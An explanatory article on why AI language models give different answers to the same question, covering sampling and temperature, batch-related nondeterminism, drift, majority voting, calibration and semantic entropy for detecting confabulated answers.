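# What run-to-run variation in AI answers shows, for evaluation, oversight and user trust

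## Why does the same question get different answers?

Run-to-run variance is the difference between an AI model's answers when it gets the same input more than once. It is normal in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most people notice it only by accident because they ask each question once. It matters to anyone judging a model from a few answers, such as a researcher scoring a test or a user deciding whether to believe a reply.

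Suppose someone asks a model what year a small-town bridge opened, and repeats the question in ten fresh conversations. Seven answers give 1931, two give 1932 and one gives 1929. Each of the ten is a run, which is one complete execution of the model on an input, ending in one answer. The answer distribution is the set of probabilities with which the model gives each possible answer to one fixed input. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) describes every output as a random draw from such a distribution. The distribution depends on the exact version of the model, the settings, the user's prompt and any hidden instructions the provider adds. People outside the provider can't see it directly, but they can estimate it from repeated runs. Here, ten runs suggest that 1931 has a probability of about 0.7, though the true figure could easily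 be 0.5 or 0.85.

### How a model picks its words

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The randomness is deliberate. Tschisgale and Wulff note that it helps avoid degenerate or repetitive prose.

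Temperature is the setting that controls how evenly the model spreads its choices over possible next tokens. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the bridge answer depends on a single token, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three years at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At 2, they flatten to roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. As the temperature falls towards 0, the leading token's probability approaches 1. At 0, the software skips the random draw and picks the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

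An early token can determine the rest of an answer, because each later token depends on the ones before it. Suppose a model can start a maths problem in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most likely opening always leads to the answer 12, and the other two always lead to 15. Sampling will give 15 in about 60% of runs, but greedy decoding (temperature 0) will give 12 every time. So temperature 0 does not guarantee the answer that the model gives most often when sampled.

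### Why answers still differ at temperature 0

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so a thousand identical requests ought to produce a thousand identical texts. Horace He put this to the test in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The model was Qwen3-235B, whose weights anyone can download, and the prompt was "Tell me about Richard Feynman", with 1,000 tokens per reply. The 1,000 requests produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common of these turned up only 78 times. All the replies agreed for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them went on to place the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". (Both are true, as it happens.)

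The explanation starts with how computers round numbers. Floating-point numbers, which chips use to store fractions and very large values, keep only a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, and the last 3.4 is lost. The computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, it calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

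Something still has to change the order from one request to the next. A popular explanation, that graphics chips run thousands of calculations at once and add the results in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong for language models. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, and the results matched to the last bit.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can add up one sum from start to finish. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a single sum across several cores and then adds the partial results. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added, so the total differs very slightly. The server is deterministic given all the requests it receives, but a single user can't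 control other people's requests, so the result appears random to that user.

A rounding difference this small can change the text only where two tokens have nearly equal scores. A long reply has many such places, and one changed token can alter everything after it. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are therefore especially susceptible. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that varying the batch size, number of chips and chip version produced significantly different responses, even under greedy decoding. Minor rounding differences in early tokens grew into different chains of thought and affected accuracy.

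Thinking Machines Lab removed this variation by rewriting the operations that involve long sums so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. All 1,000 replies about Feynman then came out identical, but a test job that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 42 seconds on the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the same work, for the model-serving program SGLang. Among commercial providers, Anthropic warned in a 2025 version of its developer reference that even at temperature 0 "the results will not be fully deterministic". Google lets developers fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws, but according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, it makes only a "best effort" to return the same response.

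*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much variation remains in practice, in a larger experiment that repeated each test configuration 30 times across twelve models, six tasks and ten reasoning strategies. A strategy here is a procedure wrapped around a model, such as a search through a tree of partial solutions. To isolate the effect of temperature, the study ran three strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, using number puzzles, college science problems and sonnet writing. Two of the nine combinations of strategy and task scored the same on every run, so they gave no information about the effect of temperature. In the other seven, scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more.

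Potatmitis and colleagues conclude that sampling is not the dominant source of the variation, but their experiment probably can't support that conclusion. One of the three strategies, Fleet of Agents, makes random choices while it searches, and all three call the model repeatedly, so a small difference in an early call changes what later calls receive. Potatmitis and colleagues list the strategies' randomness among the causes they left for future work, along with batching and other effects of the provider's infrastructure. The result does support a warning to users that setting the temperature to 0 does not make a system of this kind give the same answer every time, but it leaves open how much of the remaining variation comes from the model.

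### What a deterministic setting hides

Determinism is useful for debugging and for repeating an experiment exactly. But it changes only what the user sees, so run-to-run variance is not just a fault for engineers to remove.

In the bridge example, at temperature 0 on a perfectly reproducible server, the model answers 1931 ten times out of ten and looks certain. The underlying scores are unchanged, and at temperature 1 there would still be a combined 30% chance of getting 1932 or 1929. A fixed seed has a similar effect because it repeats the same draw. Deterministic settings hide the answer distribution without changing the model's uncertainty. Anyone who wants to learn about that uncertainty from the answers alone has to let them vary and ask repeatedly.

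The variation that remains at temperature 0 is a poor guide to the probabilities a model gives to different phrasings. The 992 to 8 split over Feynman's birthplace, for example, reflects how often server conditions changed which of two almost equally likely phrasings the model produced.

Developers are losing the ability to set temperature on the leading commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says they must remove the temperature setting from their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that level, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so developers can't set the temperature for those two. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says to omit temperature, and some values return an error. Older models can be more permissive. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for 3 November still mention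 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a non-default temperature.

Google has also limited control over temperature. On its developer forum, Manuel_Cojulun reported in *Cant change temperature using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio* that the temperature control no longer worked on Google's testing site, though requests sent by program could still change it. The reply was that Google recommends the default value for Gemini 3 models. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the setting. Outside testers of such models can only repeat runs at the provider's default, but those are at least the runs that ordinary users get.

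### Wording, model and time

People often lump run-to-run variance together with other reasons why answers differ, such as wording. A rephrased question is a new input with its own distribution of answers, so a model can be steady on each phrasing while giving different answers to different phrasings. Potatmitis and colleagues point out that the reverse also happens. When they clarified the prompts and improved how their software read the answers, the average score of every strategy rose, from 0.106 to 0.313 for plain prompting, but the run-to-run spread stayed essentially the same.

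Differences between models are a separate source of variation. In ReasonBENCH, the average score ranged from 0.23 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.76 for Gemini 3 Flash, and rerunning the models would not close that gap. Five models that give five different answers to the bridge question may each give the same answer on every run. A careful design can measure all of these effects at once. Potatmitis and colleagues cite work by Haase and colleagues (2026) that divides the variation in creative writing into parts due to the model, the prompt, the interaction of the two, and repetition within one model.

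Answers can also vary because of drift, a change in the answer distribution itself while the user holds everything fixed. Tschisgale and Wulff tested for drift by sending one physics problem to one frozen version of GPT-4o, at a temperature of 1, ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They scored the 6,930 replies from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.632, with no upward or downward trend over the three months, but the scores did rise and fall in cycles. The daily pattern differed between days of the week. Together, the cycles accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the time series, with a swing of about 0.14 points from peak to trough.

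The 20% figure refers to averages of ten replies, and averaging had already removed most of the run-to-run variance. Single replies had a standard deviation of 0.26, and the cycles account for only about 2% of their variance. Random variation therefore affects someone who asks once far more than the time of day does. Averaging hundreds of replies cancels out the random variation but not the cycle, so a researcher's replies from one busy afternoon could all be off in the same direction. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers switch to cheaper ways of running a model when demand is high, but they could not observe this. They also tested only one problem on one model, which is a narrow base for a general claim about drift.

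### Right or wrong

When an answer is simply right or wrong, a single number describes the whole distribution: p, the probability that a run gives the right answer. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average score is then p. The average of the squared scores is also p, because 1 and 0 are their own squares. The variance is the second average minus the square of the first:

p − p² = p(1 − p)

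If the bridge did open in 1931 and the model gives that answer with probability p = 0.7, the variance of its score on a single run (1 if correct, 0 if not) is p(1 − p) = 0.21. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and it is zero when p is 0 or 1. Averaging the scores from n independent runs divides the variance by n, so repeating a benchmark makes its score less noisy.

This kind of variance is larger than it may look in ReasonBENCH. ReasonBENCH breaks down the variance of scores on individual questions. Chance differences between whole runs, which raise or lower scores on all questions together, explained only 1.2% of it in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. But about a quarter (24.8% and 26.7%) stayed unexplained after the analysis also accounted for how each system does on each question. That remainder must be almost entirely variation between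 runs on the same question, which p(1 − p) measures.

The formula also gives the same variance, 0.09, for a model that is right nine times in ten and a model that is right one time in ten. Taking the majority answer would help the first but could make the second wrong every time. The variance is zero whether a model gives the right year for the bridge on every run or the wrong one.

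## Is the most frequent answer more likely to be right?

Usually it is. Someone who asks about the bridge ten times and gets 1931 seven times would naturally settle on 1931, and researchers have turned that instinct into a standard technique. Self-consistency is the method of sampling several reasoned answers and returning the most frequent final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), a team at Google, introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It works like this:

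1. Prompt the model to reason step by step and to end with a fixed phrase such as "The answer is".
2. Run the same prompt many times, with random sampling switched on.
3. Extract the final answer from each run and ignore the reasoning.
4. Count the answers and return the most frequent one.

In one test problem, a 60-mile bike trip includes a stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60, left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled runs reached the right answer, 25, by different calculations. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning tends to converge on one answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

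Wang and colleagues tested four models with 40 runs per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, choosing the most frequent answer raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. The weakest model, UL2, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Repeating one prompt also did better than varying it. On LaMDA, a vote over 40 runs of the same prompt scored 27.7%, while a vote over 40 reorderings of the prompt's worked examples, each answered by greedy decoding, scored 19.2%. The gains flattened quickly as runs were added, and the researchers suggested starting with 5 or 10 runs, which captures most of the benefit.

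### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run is right with probability p. A vote over five runs is right when at least three of them are. With p = 0.6, the chance of that is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

With p = 0.4, the same sum gives 0.32, so the vote is less likely to be right than a single run, whereas in the previous case it was more likely. In both cases, adding runs widens the gap between the vote and a single run.

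| Runs in the vote | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 5 | 99% | 68% | 52% | 32% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 85% | 54% | 15% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 98% | 58% | 2% |

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, model a whole benchmark this way, giving each question its own p. As runs are added, the vote on each question gets closer to being always right or always wrong, quickly if p is near 0 or 1 and slowly if it is near 0.5. This helps explain the flattening, because after a few runs only the votes on questions with p near 0.5 are left to change.

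When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If it has a probability of 35% and thirteen wrong answers have 5% each, 40 runs will give it about 14 votes and each wrong answer about 2, so it wins easily. But if the right answer still has 35%, one wrong answer has 45% and the remaining 20% is scattered, a vote over 40 runs picks the right answer only about 24% of the time, which is worse than asking once. With 400 runs, the chance falls to about 1%.

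Voting finds the answer that the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is true. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, and add that temperature changes which answer is most likely. As they raised the temperature, single runs became less accurate, but votes over many runs became more accurate, often peaking near a temperature of 1. With only a few runs, lower temperatures did better because the leading answer stood out after fewer runs.

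In the bridge example, the model answered 1931 in seven of the ten runs and 1932 in two. If it were equally likely to give either year, 1931 would lead by at least that much in about 9% of sets of nine such answers. The ten runs are therefore decent evidence that 1931 is the model's most likely answer, but they don't establish whether the bridge opened that year.

This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one run does not change the probabilities in the next. Fresh conversations with random sampling come close to this. Repeated questions in the same conversation are not independent, because the first answer becomes part of the input for the second. Runs with a fixed seed are not independent either, and forty of them can all give the same answer. *Reasoning in Token Economies* reports a test of a "multi-agent debate", in which six copies of GPT-3.5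 answered a question, read one another's answers and tried again. The variety of answers shrank with each round, and simple voting with the same number of queries generally did as well as the debate or better.

However, independence doesn't protect against a misconception. If training has left a model with a 45% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, independent runs will give that answer about 45% of the time.

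### How often voting backfires

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each model answered every question 64 times. For each question, Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a single run with the accuracy of a vote, which takes the most frequent answer from 64 runs. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but it raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The averages rose because fewer but larger gains, some above 65 percentage points, outweighed many modest losses.

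The headline figures overstate the harm. A question that the model gets right in 2% of runs counts as harmed when voting lowers that to zero, even though the only loss is a small chance of a lucky guess. Models that are right only about a third of the time can be expected to have many such questions. In practice, the figures show only that voting makes a model's wrong answers more stable on questions that are too hard for it.

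Whether the most frequent answer is right on such questions depends on how much the wrong answers vary between runs. They seem to vary less in reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared each of two sizes of Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. It measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If six of eight runs are wrong, and four of the six agree while the other two each differ from everything else, that chance is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. Switching reasoning on raised the average in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model.

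That should make voting less useful, but reasoning also makes the models right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the runs were correct fell from 37% to 14%, so the pattern of errors could matter on fewer questions. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Across all the models in the study, an eight-run vote on MATH-500 removed about a quarter of the errors a single run would make, with or without reasoning. On questions that a model got right in most runs, voting almost never produced a wrong answer.

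In two studies, giving more weight to the runs in which the model seemed surer did not reliably improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's votes by the probability of the text and got 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than simple counting. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, using signals such as token probabilities and the length of the reasoning. None beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests.

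Bahuguna's data suggest why. Across different questions, Qwen2.5-7B tended to give its chosen option somewhat more probability when that option was right. The study detected no such difference among runs of the same question, and voting means choosing among those runs.

### Does voting still pay for its cost?

Forty runs cost about forty times as much as one, and long reasoning makes each run expensive. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, argues that taking the most frequent answer from many runs has become wasteful because strong models rarely need it. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one run and 99.6% with fifteen, using about fifteen times as many tokens. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from twenty runs.

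Loo's evidence is thin. The Flash-Lite tests used only 250 questions, so a difference of 0.4 percentage points is one question. A second model, rather than a vote-counting program, read the runs and chose the final answer, which may explain why Flash-Lite's maths score dipped beyond fifteen runs. The Gemini 2.5 Pro result can also be read the opposite way, because going from 98% to 99.6% removes four-fifths of the errors, though that is only a handful of questions here. Fifteen runs would not be worthwhile for homework help, but they might be for a calculation that someone will build on.

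Voting over very few runs may not be worth the cost either. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026) reports that voting over three runs of an AI agent roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy on GPQA by 2.5 points.

Voting only on the questions that need it would save money, if there were a way to identify them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, calculated the most that this could achieve for small models with five runs. A perfect rule, voting only where it helps, did better than voting every time and used 23% to 30% of the computation, but applying it would require knowing the right answers. Bahuguna tested a realistic rule that accepted the leading answer if at least three-quarters of eight runs agreed on it, and otherwise continued to 64 runs. Accuracy stayed within about 0.1 points of using 64 runs for every question, while the number of runs fell by 37% for Qwen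 and 29% for Llama.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) reduced the number of runs further in a simulation that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed. The simulation used about 20 runs per question on average instead of 50, with the same error rate. Early agreement is a good sign that further runs won't change the most frequent answer, but it is harder to establish whether it also indicates that the answer is right.

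### From choosing an answer to judging confidence

The agreement rate is the share of repeated answers that match the most frequent one. For the bridge, it is 70%. Wang and colleagues noticed that answers were more accurate on questions with higher agreement rates, and proposed using low agreement as a warning that the model's uncertainty is high.

The agreement rate can be used as a probability only if it is well calibrated, which requires more than a correlation with accuracy. Calibration is the match between how confident a model appears and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, its most frequent answer is right on about 70% of the questions where its agreement rate is about 70%.

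In October 2024, OpenAI tested whether answers that models give more often are more likely to be right. It asked models each of the 4,326 short factual questions in its SimpleQA benchmark, such as who received a certain award in 2010, 100 times at a temperature of 1, then compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Accuracy rose with frequency for every model. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the two were roughly equal. GPT-4o was less well calibrated, and smaller models were less well calibrated than their larger counterparts.

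The test grouped answers only if their text matched exactly, so "12 May 1931" and "May 12, 1931" would count as different answers. Longer free-text replies need another method. The question writers also kept only questions that OpenAI models had answered incorrectly in at least one of four replies, which probably makes those models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions.

It may seem odd that frequency matches accuracy at all, since nobody trains a model to spread its answers in proportion to its chances of being right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), at Apple, offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, pays a penalty for giving low probability to whatever text actually comes next. Suppose that on some group of questions the model gives its favourite answer a probability c, and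 that this answer is right a fraction a of the time. Leaving aside how the model divides the remaining probability, its average penalty is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

which is lowest when c = a. If the model is right 60% of the time, the penalty is 0.696 at c = 0.7 and 0.673 at c = 0.6. Overconfidence is costly, and training should remove it wherever the correction is easy to learn. For that, the model has to be able to anticipate which answers it is likely to give before it starts writing.

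The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but makes no such prediction for models that reason first or that have had further training to earn rewards. In more than 650 experiments with 50 runs per question, Nakkiran and colleagues found, as expected, that nearly all the base models were well calibrated when answering directly, even those with under a billion parameters. When base models reasoned first on maths problems, they became underconfident. Their most frequent answer was usually right, and it was right more often than its share of the runs suggested.

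Models with further training, the kind people chat with, were often overconfident. The o1-preview result shows that this isn't inevitable, and researchers are trying to fix it through training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), for example, proposes rewards designed to make agreement between runs track correctness.

Ding's study shows how large the overconfidence can be. Fifty-three people on a graduate computing course ran GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question, producing 265,000 answers. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 reached an agreement rate of at least 80% in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those its most frequent answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate overall, so its high agreement was a better sign of a correct answer. When its agreement reached 80%, its most frequent answer was wrong 36% of the time. A small check on newer models, with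 48 questions and 10 runs each, found a similar pattern. At 80% agreement or above, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time.

These are hard questions with four options, which is close to a worst case for measuring confidence. Althoubi points out that multiple choice limits how well any such measure can work, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. The smaller Gemma 3 model in that study got 38.6% on GPQA, where blind guessing gets 25%. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

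Agreement between runs is a much better sign of correctness on open-ended maths. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the smaller Qwen3 model on MATH-500, agreement over eight runs had an AUROC of 0.92 with reasoning switched on and 0.95 with it off. Frequency therefore still tracks accuracy in these reasoning models, though a little less closely than with reasoning off.

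### Asking the model how sure it is

Another approach is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, which takes only one run. In the SimpleQA test, stated confidence rose with accuracy but was consistently too high. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues, most stated figures are multiples of five between 80% and 100%. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that these figures track whether a model will commit to an answer more closely than whether the answer is right, and extends the finding to four reasoning models.

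Stated confidence can still help rank answers. A model that gives 95% confidence when it is right and 85% when it is wrong is badly calibrated, but its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement rate on three mid-sized open reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. For multiple runs, they averaged the stated confidence of the runs that gave the winning answer. The combined score is the plain average of the two measures. The figures are AUROCs.

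| Signal | Maths | Other STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 run | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Agreement rate, 2 runs | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Stated confidence, 8 runs | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement rate, 8 runs | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Combined, 2 runs | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Combined, 8 runs | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

On average, the model's stated confidence was a better signal than agreement between runs at every number of runs tested. Agreement is at a particular disadvantage with two runs, because they can only match or differ, which leaves most questions with tied scores. But a second run helps a lot when the model also states its confidence. Combining both signals from two runs worked better than using either signal alone from eight.

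On some kinds of question, the ranking is the reverse of the average one. On law questions, agreement across eight runs scored 0.67 and stated confidence 0.59. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, agreement scored 0.90 and stated confidence 0.82, though that gap is uncertain because there were only 60 problems. Anyone choosing between the two signals for a particular job would need to test both on similar questions with known answers.

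## How is disagreement measured when answers are free text?

Counting only exact text matches as agreement overstates disagreement when a model answers in sentences. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" would count as three different answers. Measuring how similar the texts are can miss real disagreement, because "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1932" are almost identical as text but contradict each other.

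The best-known method is semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers spread across different meanings, ignoring wording. It is designed to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that are arbitrary and so change from run to run. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might say KRAS G12C (correct) in some runs and KRAS G12D in others.

### Entropy

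Entropy measures how evenly probability spreads over a set of possibilities. If possibility i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

−ln pᵢ is small for a likely outcome and large for an unlikely one, so it works as a measure of surprise. Entropy is the average surprise. It is 0 when one outcome is certain. With k possible outcomes, its maximum is ln k, which it reaches when all k are equally likely. Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats.

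Suppose ten runs of the bridge question produce ten full sentences, of which seven mean 1931, two mean 1932 and one means 1929. The entropy over the three meanings is

0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.80 nats

If all ten sentences have different wording, the entropy over the exact texts is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. It is also 2.30 if the ten sentences give ten different years, so entropy over texts can't be used to distinguish a model that only varies its phrasing from one that doesn't know the year.

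Unlike the agreement rate, entropy also reflects whether the less common answers agree with each other. If seven of ten answers give 1931 and the other three all give 1932, the agreement rate is 70% and the entropy is 0.61. If the other three each give a different year, the agreement rate is still 70%, but the entropy is 0.94.

### Grouping answers by meaning

The hard part is getting a computer to decide which sentences mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, rely on entailment: one sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Their method has four steps:

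1. Run the same question several times (they use ten) with random sampling switched on.
2. Compare each new answer with one answer from each existing cluster, and ask a language model whether each of the two entails the other.
3. If the entailment holds in both directions, add the new answer to that cluster. If no cluster fits, start a new one.
4. Work out the probability of each cluster and compute the entropy over the clusters.

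The model that judges entailment is also given the question, because "Paris" alone is not a claim. It has to check both directions because a vague answer can follow from a specific one. "It opened in May 1931" entails "It opened in 1931", but the reverse doesn't hold because the second sentence doesn't give the month.

There are two ways to do the last step. The standard version uses the probability the model gave to each text. Suppose three runs produce two differently worded answers that mean 1931, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10, and one that means 1932, with probability 0.10. The clusters total 0.40 and 0.10. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2, and an entropy of 0.50. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues first adjust each probability for the length of the text, since long sentences would otherwise look very improbable. They admit that this adjustment has little theoretical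 justification, though it has worked in experiments.

The text-only version, known as discrete semantic entropy, estimates each cluster's probability from the share of answers in it. Two of the three answers mean 1931, so the clusters get probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy is 0.64. The 0.80 for the bridge was calculated the same way. With enough runs, these shares settle at the true probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly even with ten runs. The text-only version is therefore useful for the many commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty, these include GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

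### When the grouping goes wrong

Farquhar and colleagues report a case where their method failed. They asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the answers in separate clusters and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Entropy over the plain texts handled this case correctly.

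A looser rule, which the researchers used in their tests on longer passages, would fix that example. It merges two answers if either entails the other and neither contradicts the other. But under this rule, "1998" can merge with either "1 October 1998" or "3 June 1998", which contradict each other. Since the method compares a new answer with only one member of each cluster, the result could depend on which answer came first.

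The method can also make the opposite error and treat different answers as the same. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the research group behind the method, describes one case. The question was what encephalitis is an inflammation of, and the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although the difference mattered. OATML advises anyone using the method in a product to check real examples first.

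### Do people see the same disagreement?

People's judgement is the natural standard for whether two answers mean the same thing. To collect such judgements, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, took 50 questions about short stories and 50 real prompts from chatbot users, and had one of three small open models answer each prompt ten times. Then 2,976 people each rated the similarity of five pairs of answers on a six-point scale. At least five people rated each pair, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings before averaging.

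The researchers compared these ratings with automatic measures using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. For pairs of answers, the best automatic measure overall was the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.75. For the Llama model, the correlation was lower on real prompts than on story questions (0.70 against 0.91). For Mistral, it was low on both (0.51 and 0.53).

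Wu and colleagues also scored each answer by its average similarity to the other nine. Here the sentence encoder and a combination of 16 scores based on the model's token-level outputs each reached about 0.8. Semantic entropy matched human ratings less closely than either. They conclude that automatic measures are no substitute for human ratings.

Part of the mismatch probably comes from the small number of human ratings, since some averages rest on only three. Part also arises because people give partial credit for similar answers, while semantic entropy treats all clusters as equally different. If answers about a bridge's opening year are split between 1931 and 1932, they get the same entropy as answers split in the same proportions between 1931 and 1870.

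In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue that this also hurts error detection, especially as models write longer sentences. Two long answers may share most of their content without entailing each other, and answers within one cluster may differ in ways that don't affect the entropy. Their alternative uses how similar each pair of answers is. It did better than semantic entropy on two models, Phi-3 and Llama 3, in question answering, summarisation and translation.

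### How well does it find wrong answers?

AUROC is the usual score for a detector like this. It is the share of pairs, each made of one wrong and one right answer, in which the wrong answer has the higher entropy, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model answers five questions. Its two wrong answers have entropies of 0.80 and 0, and its three right answers have 0.33, 0 and 0, which makes six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.80 has the higher entropy in all three of its pairs. The wrong answer at 0 has the lower entropy in one pair and ties in two, so it adds 1. The AUROC is 4 out of 6, or 0.67. The second wrong answer lowers the score because the model repeated it in every run, and no measure of disagreement can detect an error like that.

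Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of task and model. The five tasks were trivia, general knowledge, biology, questions people had typed into Google, and simple maths problems, with 400 test questions each. The six models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Each model answered in one sentence, without any source text to consult. The researchers calculated the entropy from ten runs per question. GPT-4 then marked the answer from a separate run, at a temperature of 0.1, against a reference answer.

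| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy, without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

For the second method, the researchers showed the model its own sampled answers and some solved examples, then measured the probability it gave to "True". This method worked better on larger models. Semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

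These scores count every wrong answer, including the consistent ones that semantic entropy can't detect, so Farquhar and colleagues regard them as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations were a major share of the models' errors, because the trained classifier could in principle detect other kinds of error too, yet did worse than semantic entropy. That inference seems reasonable for models from 2023, though the classifier may have been weak. Confabulations may be a smaller share of newer models' errors. In Althoubi's tests, switching on reasoning made a model's wrong answers match one another more often, which leaves less disagreement to detect.

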